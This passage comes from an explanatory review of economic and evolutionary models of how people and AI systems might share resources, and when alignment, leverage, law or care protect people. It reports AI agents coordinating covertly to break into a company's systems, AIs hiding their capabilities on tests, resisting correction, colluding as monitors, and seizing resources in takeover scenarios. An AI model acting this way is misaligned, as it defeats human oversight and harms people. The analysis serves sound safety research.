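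With the values in the worked example, selection favours full alignment when the AI systems cannot repair themselves. It favours no alignment once self-repair exceeds about 2.4 per cent of human capacity, or 34 per cent if instances behave independently. How similarly copies behave therefore matters as much as how much they depend on people.

Real AI agents seem to fall somewhere between acting independently and all acting alike. Brennan and colleagues describe an OpenAI test in 2026 in which about 1,200 agents each had a separate computing environment. The agents found a part of the system that they could all reach and used it to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them then took part in breaking into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An independent investigation found that some agents refused or held back.

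### What lineages inherit

Selection works as the model describes only if a lineage passes its policy on to its successors. Boudry and Friederich argue in *The Selfish Machine?* that AI development often doesn't work this way. Companies borrow ideas from each other, so traits spread between lineages, and engineers may redesign a system instead of making small changes to the last one. If a company can copy a rival's useful features without also spending resources on helping people, the rival's lineage loses part of its advantage. But companies could also copy the helpful behaviour if people reward it.

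Lo and Zhao's companion paper, *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026), examines AI that passes on what it has learned, or that generates several variants of itself and keeps the best. When learning works well enough, both kinds of AI adapt faster than a population that relies on selection alone. Alignment might then disappear much sooner after restrictions end than it does in the simulations, but it might also appear sooner where people reward it.

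### Who chooses what gets copied

At present, people decide which AI systems to copy. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) notes that developers, consumers and regulators all influence which models get used, banned or copied. Boudry and Friederich compare this to domestication. Dogs that attack people often leave no offspring because their owners kill them or stop them from breeding, and developers could likewise discard AI that seeks power. Domesticated AI could still be dangerous, since an army could select systems for their ability to kill.

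Dan Hendrycks, whose argument they criticise, anticipated this objection in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). He argues that developers do not choose freely, because competition leads them to choose what succeeds in the market. He therefore considers nearly all industrial AI development a form of natural selection.

Lo and Zhao's formula suggests judging between these views by how reliably copying and repair go to systems that benefit people, whether a developer or a market makes the choice. A company will normally restore its own profitable system after a failure without asking whether the system benefits the public. If profit is a poor guide to public benefit, targeting accuracy may be too low for selection to favour any alignment.

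The model fits best if AI systems can copy themselves without permission but still need people to repair them after serious failures. Boudry and Friederich call it "going feral" when AI escapes human control over its reproduction, and agree that this could be very dangerous. Researchers disagree about how close it is. Accused of exaggerating, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) argue in *Reply to Boudry* that the possible harm is serious enough to justify precautions before anyone is certain. Rana and Singh (2026) note in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* that regulators have no measurable threshold for telling when AI has moved from human-controlled breeding to open evolution.

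### What counts as help and harm

The model also separates aligned from self-directed action too sharply. An instance earns its resources partly by doing work that people pay for. If it spends all its earnings on more copies, Lo and Zhao count it as self-directed and assume that it harms people, even though its customers may have benefited from the work.

Another problem with their equation for human growth is that population size is a poor measure of welfare. People in rich countries live longer than their ancestors but have fewer children, and in many of these countries deaths now exceed births. An AI that made people healthier and richer could speed up this decline, and would then count as harmful under the equation. Lo and Zhao describe their treatment of people as deliberately simplified. The formula for the aligned share doesn't use this equation, so it could hold even if the predictions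 about population size were wrong.

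## A model of bargaining between people and AI

In Lo and Zhao's model, people can keep AI helpful by choosing which systems to repair. Mohseni examines the broader hope that people and AI will need each other, and that their relationship will therefore stay good for both. Mohseni's model treats people and AI as two parties that divide the world's resources. A party's preferences summarise what it reliably does, so the model can apply even if AI has no feelings or desires.

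People have leverage in this model if they can withhold something the AI needs or make conflict damaging to it. Mohseni concludes that once they can do neither, they stay as well off as before AI only if the AI cares about them.

### Better than a fight but worse than before

A shopkeeper earns 100 a day. A gang moves in nearby and could smash the shop, which would cut the shopkeeper's earnings to 40, so the shopkeeper pays the gang 50 a day to stay away. Nobody gets hurt, and both sides do better than if they had failed to agree. But the shopkeeper now keeps only 50 a day and would be better off if the gang had never come.

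The 100 is the shopkeeper's no-interaction baseline, which is how well a party does without the other. The 40 is the disagreement point, which is how well a party does if the two fail to agree. Bargaining theory, which goes back to the mathematician John Nash, predicts that neither party will accept less than its disagreement point. An agreement could still leave either party below its baseline, so a peaceful agreement may not be a mutualism.

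In the model, people's baseline is their welfare before AI, and the AI's baseline is what it would produce with all the world's resources and no human help. If the two sides fail to agree, the result could be war, but an AI could also leave people with less by outbidding them for land, energy and materials.

*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) compares peace with war instead. In one example, a war between people and AI would destroy 20 per cent of all resources, and each side would have an even chance of winning the rest. Fighting would therefore give each side 40 per cent on average, so both would do better with a peaceful split that gave each at least 41 per cent. But people may have owned everything before AI arrived. Whether 41 per cent would leave them better off than before depends on how much more they could do with those resources.

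### When exchange is enough

Let *x* be people's share of resources, and let *g* be the productivity of resources in human hands, which AI increases. Mohseni's formula for human welfare is

1 − e⁻ᵍˣ.

Welfare rises as people get more, but each addition raises it less than the one before. Before AI, people had all the resources (*x* = 1) and *g* was 1, so their welfare was 0.63. With AI, they reach the same level when *gx* = 1, which takes a share of 1/*g*. If *g* is 4, people need only a quarter of the resources to be as well off as they were before AI.

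The AI's output equals the share of resources it keeps multiplied by its capability, which is its output per unit of resources. It produces this much only if people get enough to sustain their work and the institutions and infrastructure behind it. If they get less, the AI produces only a fraction of this amount, and that fraction is its independence.

Now take an AI that doesn't care about people at all. With a deal, it gets 1 − *x* of its full output. Without people, it has all the resources but produces only the fraction it can manage alone. It therefore gains from a deal only if people's share is less than 1 minus its independence. People gain only if their share is more than 1/*g*, and it must also be large enough to sustain their work. A share that satisfies both sides exists only if

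independence < 1 − (the larger of 1/*g* and the share that sustains human work).

Capability doesn't appear in the condition, because it multiplies the AI's output equally with and without people.

Suppose that *g* is 4 and that 5 per cent of resources is enough to sustain human work. Exchange can protect people only while the AI's independence is below 0.75. At an independence of 0.5, a deal that gives people 30 per cent of resources makes them 11 per cent better off than before AI, and the AI gets 70 per cent of its full output instead of 50 per cent. At 0.8, the AI would give up at most 20 per cent of resources, and even that would leave people 13 per cent worse off than before AI.

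Even when the condition shows that a good deal is possible, the two sides may agree on a worse one. Nash's solution is the share that maximises the product of the two sides' gains over their disagreement points. Mohseni's version gives more weight to the side with more bargaining power, including advantages such as patience and speed. The table continues the example, assuming that people would lose half their earlier welfare if the two sides failed to agree.

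| AI's independence | Equal bargaining power: people's share, and welfare compared with before AI | AI has 80% of the bargaining power: people's share, and welfare compared with before AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40%, welfare 126% | 24%, welfare 97% |
| 0.5 | 26%, welfare 103% | 17%, welfare 77% |
| 0.7 | 19%, welfare 84% | 13%, welfare 65% |

All six cases meet the condition, yet people end up better off than before AI in only two. An AI with enough bargaining power can leave people slightly worse off even if it can do nothing without them. At the limit of its bargaining power, it gives them only enough to keep them working or enough to match what they would have without an agreement, whichever is more. In Mohseni's own illustration, where the AI's independence and bargaining power rise together, exchange stops protecting people at an independence of about 0.34, although the condition holds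 up to 0.67.

People's other source of leverage is the damage they could do if bargaining failed. If *g* is 4, people facing a fully independent AI that doesn't care about them would have to be able to destroy more than a quarter of its output. Salib and Goldstein suggest doing this with a "dead hand" system that would destroy resources valuable to AI after a takeover. This would be deterrence rather than mutualism, since the AI would do better if people didn't exist.

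Mohseni assumes that this leverage shrinks as AI becomes more capable. Sabotage that destroys 3 units of output takes 30 per cent from an AI that produces 10 and 3 per cent from one that produces 100. But if people could cut off the electricity that all the AI's output depends on, the damage would grow with that output. The assumption is therefore weakest for an AI with a single point of failure.

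### Comparative advantage and energy

The economics writer Noah Smith (2024), in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, argues that most people could have well-paid jobs even if AI did every task better. His argument rests on comparative advantage, which is why a surgeon who types fast still hires a secretary. Suppose some amount of computing power could produce $1,000 of value in a medical appointment or $2,000 in electrical engineering, while a human doctor produces $200 in the same appointment. Using the AI for the appointment would give up $2,000 of engineering to gain $1,000 of medicine. It makes more sense to leave the appointment to the doctor, even though the AI is five times better at it.

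On this view, people remain useful as AI improves, because the other uses of its computing power become more valuable too. Salib and Goldstein apply the principle to an AI with its own goal of finding prime numbers. It might pay people to maintain its servers, because any computing power it used to steer a repair robot would be unavailable for finding primes.

Mohseni replies that comparative advantage shows that people add to the AI's output, but not how much. If human work accounts for a tenth of that output, the AI gives up at most a tenth of the resources in exchange for the work. With *g* at 4, everyone would have a job but be about half as well off as before AI.

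An economic analysis described by Fortune (2026) reaches a more favourable result. It values a human skill at the cost of the computing power needed to replicate it, and finds that average wages rise if computing power and human skill are the only scarce resources, although labour plays a smaller part in the economy.

But energy and land are also scarce, and people need both, so Smith makes an exception. He writes that if companies could turn energy into computing power without running into other limits, it could make economic sense to starve people to run more AI. He points out that horses' comparative advantage in pulling things didn't save them. US energy use averages roughly 9 kilowatts per person, enough to run several AI chips with their cooling. In Smith's exceptional case, a worker would have to be worth more than those chips.

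Salib and Goldstein also accept the exception. They expect an AI limited mainly by energy to seize the power supply and let people starve. They add that a more capable AI might overcome the energy shortage by inventing fusion reactors, after which chips could again be its main constraint.

Smith doubts that energy will become the only limit, because the cost of a chip factory has doubled about every four years for reasons unrelated to energy prices. He also expects governments to step in before people starve. When he reposted *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* in 2026, he called for laws to keep data centres from using too much of the energy and land that people need. Government would then be protecting people, and comparative advantage would keep their work valuable only as long as the legal limits held. A reply to Smith, *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies*, objects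 that the principle relies on simplifying assumptions that fail once AI is strong enough.

### Suppliers who undercut each other

In the model so far, people bargain as one party. If they compete to supply the same thing, they may get much less, however badly the AI needs it. Suppose several groups of technicians can all maintain an AI's power plants, and each group would fall to half its earlier welfare without the work. If one group asks for 90 per cent of its earlier welfare, another can ask for 85. They keep undercutting each other until the winner gets barely more than half. Mohseni proves that identical groups competing in this way each end up with their disagreement payoff.

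In Barclay's calculation for two partners, a partner that is easy to replace likewise gets less unseen help. The technicians could avoid this by bargaining jointly, as a trade union does. People can also gain from competition if several AIs bid for their help, but no AI would bid more than that help is worth to it, and that value disappears as AI becomes independent. Copies of a single model might not bid against each other.

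A group that controls something AI can't get elsewhere may do very well. In one of Mohseni's examples, 5 per cent of people control the supply of computing power. Even if the AI doesn't care about them at all, they stay better off than before AI until its independence passes 0.92. Everyone else needs the AI to care about them a great deal to be better off, even when its independence is 0.5. The gap at 0.5 comes entirely from Mohseni's assumptions that this majority has less bargaining power and more to lose in a conflict. Still, controlling AI by controlling chips gives leverage to whoever holds the chips, and other people then depend on how that group treats them.

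### Care in place of leverage

When the AI is fully independent, exchange cannot make up for a lack of care. Mohseni defines alignment as the weight, from 0 to 1, that the AI gives to human welfare:

AI's payoff = (1 − alignment) × its own output + alignment × human welfare.

Suppose the AI's capability is 10 and *g* is 4. Giving people the quarter of resources they need takes away 2.5 units of the AI's output and raises human welfare from 0 to 0.63. By the stake rule, the AI's stake in human welfare must exceed the cost divided by the benefit, or 2.5/0.63, which is about 4. The stake here is alignment divided by (1 − alignment), so alignment must be at least 0.80. In general,

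alignment > (capability/*g*) / (capability/*g* + 0.63).

This minimum holds for any way of bargaining. If the AI has all the bargaining power, the requirement is somewhat higher.

| Capability | *g* | Share people need | Minimum alignment under any bargain | Alignment needed if the AI has all the bargaining power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 25% | 0.80 | 0.87 |
| 100 | 4 | 25% | 0.98 | 0.99 |
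| 1,000 | 4 | 25% | 0.997 | 0.999 |
| 100 | 40 | 2.5% | 0.80 | 0.87 |
| 1,000 | 400 | 0.25% | 0.80 | 0.87 |

In the first three rows, the quarter of resources that people need becomes increasingly valuable to the AI. In the last two, human productivity grows in step with capability, so people need a smaller share and the alignment requirement stays the same. The conclusion that alignment must become nearly perfect therefore depends on what Mohseni calls the premise of insatiable goals. This premise is that, as capability grows, the value of an extra unit of resources to the AI rises without limit relative to its value to people.

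Part of the premise is plausible, because more resources help with almost any open-ended goal. But an AI that needed only a certain amount of output would have little use for more. Human needs also have a physical minimum, since no technology will let people live without food. Even so, a fixed amount of food can become a tiny share of a growing economy. The premise depends on whether that share shrinks more slowly than the AI's use for resources grows.

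The alignment figures also depend on the units used for output and welfare, so an alignment of 0.98 has no meaning by itself. Mohseni relies on the direction of the trend, which is the same in any fixed units.

An AI might also learn to care about a measurable stand-in for human welfare, such as how satisfied people say they are. If its alignment is nominally 0.9 but only half of the stand-in follows actual welfare, it bargains like an AI with an alignment of 0.82.

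### AI with no reason to do harm

Matthew Barnett, who writes about the economics of AI, argued in 2024 that people would become less of an obstacle to AI as they lost their influence. Few people today have any reason to harm hunter-gatherers, who don't stand in their way. But if hunter-gatherers ran the world's major governments, people who hated their policies would have a reason to fight them. Barnett expects people to become easier for AI to destroy over time, but he also expects AI to gain less by doing so.

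Mohseni agrees that an AI which took nothing from people would leave them at their baseline, even if it neither needed nor cared about them. The relationship would no longer be a mutualism, but people would lose nothing. Barnett's argument is weaker when people have something the AI can use. Many hunter-gatherers lost their land to farmers who had no quarrel with them but wanted the land. Barnett considers a similar comparison with wild animals, which people often kill by clearing forests, but doubts that AI would treat people this way.

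A critic who debated Barnett argued that peaceful bargaining could turn into extortion. As AI became stronger, it could demand more for leaving people alone. In the end it might offer them a painless death if they didn't resist, and both sides could prefer this to a war. Barnett answered that people would still be no worse off than if AI had never existed, because AI would create so much new wealth. He expects that even in bad cases they could at least retire comfortably.

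New wealth alone doesn't guarantee the baseline that this answer claims. In the earlier example, AI makes resources four times as productive in human hands, but people can still end up worse off because they have too few resources left. They would avoid this if they owned enough and could keep it. If AI drove up the price of land, landowners could grow rich by selling some of it, while tenants could lose their homes. Barnett's case therefore relies heavily on property rights.

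Mohseni also considers people for whom no amount of consumption would make up for losing the ability to correct the AI. Suppose the AI has all the bargaining power and its goals are fully satisfied, and people care equally about consumption and control. If full control would lead them to correct the AI with a probability of 10 per cent, the AI will accept correction only if its alignment is at least 0.17. If the probability is 90 per cent, the minimum rises to 0.64, because better oversight gives the AI more reason to resist it. This result doesn't require insatiable goals, so some alignment can be necessary even if people's material needs are easy to meet.

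### Contracts, law and humanity

Barnett, like Salib and Goldstein, favours giving AI some legal rights. Salib and Goldstein argue that under present law a company can switch off or retrain an AI whose goals it dislikes, which gives the AI a reason to attack first. People who expect this have a reason to strike before it does. Salib and Goldstein would let AIs make enforceable contracts, own property and sue for damages. Each side could then gain more from continued trade than from a single attack.

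In Salib and Goldstein's illustration, a successful surprise attack is worth 5,000 to the attacker and an ordinary exchange is worth 3 to each side. After 1,667 exchanges, each side has earned more than 5,000. Salib and Goldstein leave out the preference for earlier gains over later ones, and write that including it would generally just mean more exchanges would be needed. But if each exchange were worth 0.06 per cent less than the one before, endless trade would never be worth more than 5,000. With one exchange a day, this is a discount of about 20 per cent a year. If people and AIs made billions of contracts, as Salib and Goldstein expect, trade could still be worth far more than an attack.

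Attacking is still rational for a side that expects the other to attack, so the two sides must also trust each other. Salib and Goldstein think granting AIs legal rights could help by showing that people intend to cooperate. They would not give AIs a right to copy or improve themselves freely, because AIs that did so could quickly become too powerful to gain from trade.

They set aside AI that could reliably overpower humanity, and concede that these rights would do little good once people had nothing valuable to offer. Mohseni agrees about this limit but expects AI to reach it as it becomes more capable, while they think trade could last a very long time.

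The economist Robin Hanson's argument depends less on people having something to sell. In 2009 he argued that respecting a law that everyone can accept matters more for AI than sharing human values. Someone choosing a country to retire to would want it to protect property and sell good things cheaply, and would care much less about its residents' stated values. Hanson hopes that people could live on what they own if AIs used the same law to keep peace with people as among themselves.

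In the example with *g* at 4, a law that secured people more than a quarter of all resources would leave them better off than before AI, even if the AI did not care about them. AIs that also relied on the law might hesitate to weaken it. But a law can protect some owners from each other and exclude everyone else. The American slave states enforced contracts between slaveholders while treating enslaved people as property. Mohseni asks who would enforce the law once people had lost their leverage. If other AIs enforced it, people would depend on those AIs caring about them. If the law were instead enforced by a constraint built into an AI, that constraint would itself be a form of alignment.

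The philosopher David Hume considered a similar inequality in *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751). He imagined creatures living among us that could reason but were too weak to resist us or make us feel their resentment. He thought we would owe them no justice, strictly speaking, and that they could own nothing without our permission. In his view, rules of property exist because they are useful to people who live as rough equals. But he thought the laws of humanity would still bind us "to give gentle usage to these creatures".

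In Mohseni's terms, justice as Hume describes it ends when the weaker side loses its leverage, and what he calls humanity is a form of care. Hume could expect some humanity from people because he considered sympathy part of human nature. An AI would have to acquire something comparable, probably from training. Hume also knew that humanity often fails. He wrote that Europeans' superiority over American Indians had tempted them to abandon humanity as well as justice.

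### Promises about the future

People could try to secure a good agreement while they still have leverage, but a party that is about to become stronger has trouble making believable promises. Suppose that *g* is 4, the AI's independence is 0.5 and bargaining power is equal, so people are 3 per cent better off than before AI. They can stop there or allow a more capable AI, which would double *g* to 8 but raise the AI's independence to 0.9 and give it all the bargaining power.

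The AI would then give people only the 5 per cent of resources that sustains their work, which would leave them about half as well off as before AI. People who foresee this will stop, so both sides will miss a better outcome. If people could count on getting 15 per cent, they would be 11 per cent better off than before AI, and the AI would have more resources than it does now and use them better. But once the AI can produce 90 per cent of its full output alone, it has no incentive to leave people 15 per cent. Mohseni proves that a binding promise would prevent such losses. Enforcement would have to keep working even though the AI might by then be able to outwit the enforcers.

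A moderately caring AI can make this problem worse. In one of Mohseni's examples, if the AI has no alignment, people stop in 65 per cent of possible later situations even though both sides lose by it. The figure rises to 86 per cent at an alignment of 0.8, because such an AI treats people generously at first and gives them more to lose by continuing. It falls to zero once alignment reaches 0.998.

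People also have to decide when to halt an AI. If they would halt any AI they knew to be highly capable, every such AI has an incentive to do badly on capability tests. An aligned AI might do this to keep helping people, and a misaligned one to pursue its own ends. Mohseni finds that all highly capable AIs hide what they can do if they lose little by doing so, tests seldom detect it, and such AIs are not too common. People then learn little about an AI's capability from a poor test result, and they can't tell from evidence of hiding whether it is aligned. Mohseni therefore advises against halting an AI because of its capability alone.

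### Less caring variants

Even an AI that cares enough may lose ground to variants that care less. Suppose aligned variants leave people a quarter of their resources, misaligned ones leave them nothing, and each variant grows in proportion to what it keeps. Monitors can remove some of a misaligned variant's resources if they detect it. Misaligned variants spread if

chance of detection × share of resources removed < share that aligned variants leave to people.

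If monitors detect a misaligned variant 40 per cent of the time and remove half of its resources when they do, it loses 20 per cent on average. Aligned variants give up 25 per cent, so the misaligned variants spread. If monitors detect a misaligned variant 60 per cent of the time, it loses 30 per cent on average and dies out.

The outcome can change if the monitors are AIs from the same population and only the aligned ones report misconduct. The detection rate then falls as misaligned variants become more common. With an initial detection rate of 60 per cent, aligned variants prevail only while fewer than one in six variants is misaligned, and above that level misaligned variants take over. Mohseni recommends drawing monitors from outside the population they watch.

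A single generous AI can't make up for the others indefinitely. Each AI that cares about people benefits when another one provides for them, so the less caring ones leave the giving to those that care more. The AIs that give then grow more slowly and control a shrinking part of the economy. Mohseni shows that if any AI with resources is insufficiently aligned, people's share eventually falls to or below the level that restores their earlier welfare.

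These results assume that an AI spreads faster by keeping more resources, which may be false where developers decide what gets copied. Mohseni counts a developer's decision to retire a misaligned system as a sanction, so the model allows for such choices but doesn't predict them. The less people need, the smaller the penalty required to stop misaligned variants. If aligned variants had to leave people only 2.5 per cent of resources, an average penalty of just over 2.5 per cent would be enough.

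### Which conclusions depend on the assumptions

Mohseni assumes insatiable goals and that AI becomes more independent as it becomes more capable. The second assumption may be wrong if the economy keeps creating new work that people do better than AI. People also disagree about how soon AI could supply itself.

| Conclusion | Requires rising independence? | Requires insatiable goals? |
|---|---|---|
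| An AI with strong bargaining power can leave people worse off than before AI | No | No |
| Identical suppliers who compete get only their disagreement payoff | No | No |
| Exchange eventually stops protecting people, whatever the bargaining power | Yes | No |
| People stop AI development because they can't trust its later terms | Not necessarily; greater bargaining power can be enough | No |
| AI without care eventually leaves people below their baseline | Yes, and people must also lose something if bargaining fails | No |
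| The alignment required becomes nearly perfect | Yes | Yes |
| Less aligned variants spread if sanctions are weak | No, but variants that keep more must grow faster | No |

Mohseni tested how much the second premise matters by solving the model for 16,384 combinations of values. People needed an alignment of at least 0.9 in about 42 per cent of cases when the value of the AI's goals grew with its capability, and in none when it didn't. Exchange alone was enough in 37 per cent of cases either way. Mohseni chose the ranges of values, so these percentages don't measure how likely each outcome is.

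Some of the model's results don't depend on AI becoming more independent of people, and these matter sooner. For example, technicians who compete for the same work can lose most of its value while AI still can't run without them.
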